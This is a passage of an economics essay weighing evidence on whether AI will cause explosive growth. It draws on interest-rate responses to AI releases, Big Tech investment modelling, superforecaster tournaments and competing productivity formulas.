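*Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) makes the recent rise in rates harder to attribute to AI. Many estimates put the natural rate, the real interest rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed, about 1 percentage point higher than in 2020. Christensen and Rudebusch added up only the changes within three-day windows around AI releases and got a fall of 0.23 to 0.35 points. News about government budgets explained about a fifth of the rise, and they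 call the rest a puzzle. They allow that investors may learn about AI more gradually, from company results and rumours. Even so, their finding weakens the case for counting higher real rates, as the Stanford tracker does, as a sign of a transformation.

In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, yields fell because the average AI release led investors to lower either their forecast of annual consumption growth, by about 0.05 percentage points, or the yearly chance they gave to an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 points. They also discuss how inequality could lower yields. If AI mainly enriches shareholders, those who hold safe bonds may expect to be poorer and save more, even while the economy grows faster.

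Lustig, Kung and Paron (2026) suggest in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that good news about AI makes government debt safer. When the economy grows faster, tax revenue rises much more than spending does. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would raise the value of US government debt by $1.3 trillion. This probably explains only part of the fall in yields. The effect should work mainly by reducing the extra return investors want for taking risks. Christensen and Rudebusch tried to remove that extra return from their measure of the natural rate, and the rate still fell.

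Interest rates move by around a tenth of a percentage point in response to new AI models, far less than they should rise if investors confidently expected explosive growth. These responses don't refute the interest-rate argument, but they do mean that a small rise in rates is not a reliable sign that investors are becoming more optimistic about AI.

### The productivity boom that would justify the spending

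Technology companies are investing as if they expect much more from AI than bond prices suggest. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together invested $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025. Forecasts for 2026 add up to $755 billion. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) estimates $1,090 billion for 2027 and calculates how much more productive AI would have to become for the spending to break even.

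In their model, a company wants equipment in proportion to how productive that equipment is. If AI becomes B times as productive, the companies want B times as much of it. A quarter of the equipment wears out each year, so investment of $155 billion in 2022 implies that they owned about $620 billion worth. After the boom, they replace what has worn out, build up to the new level in a single year, and then replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three years. In billions of dollars,

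total investment = 620 × (0.25 + (B − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × B)

The total for 2024 to 2027 is $2,452 billion, which makes B about 2.7. If the boom turned out smaller, the companies would lose money on the investment.

The AI sector was only about 3 percent of the economy before the boom, so a 2.7-fold expansion would add about 5 percent to total output by 2030, or less than 1 percent a year. The companies could be right to spend a trillion dollars a year on AI even if explosive growth never happens.

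Wachter and Wachter get larger effects by adding further booms of the same size, with a 50 percent chance of one in 2029 and again in 2030:

| Further booms | Probability | Extra output by 2030 | AI sector's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| One | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| Two | 25% | 58% | 39% |

They call the last case a singularity, but 58 percent over seven years is only about 7 percent a year on top of ordinary growth. They chose the 50 percent chance to represent the greatest possible uncertainty, and it doesn't come from the investment data either.

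The 2.7 figure is an estimate of what managers must believe, and managers can be wrong. Wachter and Wachter point to the fibre-optic networks of the late 1990s, which companies built for demand that didn't come in time. Each company may also be investing as if it will win a market that only one of them can win. Treating each company separately still implies a boom, with figures of 2.0 for Amazon and 6.1 for Oracle.

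The model also adds the AI sector's output to the rest of the economy's output, as if either could replace the other. If people still do essential work, further booms would add less to total output than the table suggests.

Their results for interest rates help to reconcile the evidence from technology companies with the evidence from the bond market. They expect long-run growth of about 7 percent a year, yet the interest rate on a safe bond rises by only half a percentage point, because the booms are so uncertain that people also want to save as a precaution. The 7 percent figure is shaky because they derived it from the low dividends on American shares. Many companies return money by buying back shares instead, so low dividends exaggerate how fast investors expect total payouts to grow.

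### Superforecasters and AI experts

Forecasters can give probabilities directly, so nobody has to infer them from prices. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on risks to humanity for 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, according to a summary Hadshar wrote with the institute. Superforecasters have a record of accurate predictions, though the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* notes that the record covers short time horizons.

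For one question, superforecasters and AI experts estimated the probability that world output would grow by more than 15 percent in some year before 2100. The median superforecaster's estimate fell from 5 percent to 2.5 percent after the debate, while the median AI expert's stayed at 25 percent.

The organisers had hoped for more agreement. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, they planned for experts to supply knowledge and superforecasters to supply skill at prediction, with prizes to encourage them to converge. In a follow-up study on the danger from AI, participants spent 20 to 80 hours exchanging arguments and still didn't agree. An August 2026 essay in *Asterisk* attributes this to the beliefs they started with.

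Starting beliefs are hard to overcome because people can reason correctly from the same evidence and still disagree. Suppose both groups see new evidence that is five times as likely if explosive growth is coming as if it isn't. A superforecaster who starts at 2.5 percent should move to about 11 percent, and an AI expert who starts at 25 percent should move to about 63 percent. The gap between them, in percentage points, would be wider than before.

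Neither group is obviously right. Nobody has a record of forecasting growth 80 years ahead, and people who expect AI to change everything are more likely to become AI experts. The tournament also ended a month before ChatGPT came out. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of explosive growth at roughly even, which was higher than either group's estimate.

### One formula, two forecasts

Forecasts for the next decade disagree almost as much. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares two from 2024, one by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu and one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel. Both multiply the same four numbers to estimate how much AI will raise total factor productivity in ten years:

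| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI could affect | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks worth automating | 23% | 50% |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of the value produced | 53.5% | 57% |
| Gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

The tenfold gap is the product of three smaller differences. Aghion and Bunel's figure is three times as high in the first row, about twice as high in the second and one and a half times as high in the third.

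Anthropic's economic scenarios, by Korinek, Jones and three co-authors, use a similar formula. Productivity rises over six years by 0.7 percent in the modest scenario, 3.1 percent in the substantial and 13.4 percent in the extreme. According to Moll and Imas, output growth reaches double digits only in the extreme scenario.

People who work on AI often expect faster growth. Moll and Imas say that predictions of double-digit growth are common among AI insiders, citing Tom Cunningham's collection of growth forecasts for 2025 to 2035. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested 10 to 15 percent a year, and the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner has suggested 30 percent or more. One Anthropic researcher advises people to plan for the economy to double repeatedly in the 2030s.

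Acemoglu's formula could never produce such numbers. Even if AI could do every task, every task were worth automating and the cost fell to zero, the gain would equal labour's share, about 57 percent, or 4.6 percent a year over ten years. The formula measures a one-time saving on work people already do, and it leaves out machines that build more machines and machines that do research. It is a reasonable way to estimate the effects of AI as a tool, but it can't be used to test whether full automation would make growth explode.

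### Right about AI, wrong about growth

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd checked 18 months of predictions about AI. Superforecasters and the public were the least accurate. AI experts did better but still expected too little progress, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 percent by September.

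This is a good reason to trust superforecasters less about how quickly AI will improve. It also suggests that estimates like Acemoglu's, which depend on how many tasks AI can do and how cheaply, are more likely to be too low than too high. But forecasting output also requires knowing how fast companies will reorganise, what people will spend money on and which tasks will remain scarce. Todd's results don't show that AI experts are better at predicting any of these. While AI was beating the forecasts in mathematics, American productivity growth only returned to its long-run average.

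Revenue is a poor guide for similar reasons. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count they reached $100 billion in July. That is about 0.3 percent of American output, and part of it comes from customers abroad. Five more doublings would bring it to a tenth of today's output, but the economy would not necessarily be a tenth larger. If a company spends $1 million on AI instead of on call-centre staff and answers the same number of calls, AI revenue rises by $1 million but the company produces no more. Total output grows only if the former staff find other useful work, or if the company uses AI to do more.

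Revenue can also understate what AI contributes. If competition drives down the price of AI, AI companies may earn little while their customers produce much more, as happened with computers.

Moll has bet that output per person in the United States will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033. He would win even if growth reached 12 percent a year, about six times the trend of the past century, so the bet will test the boldest forecasts from the AI industry but not his and Imas's own baseline of 4 to 5 percent.
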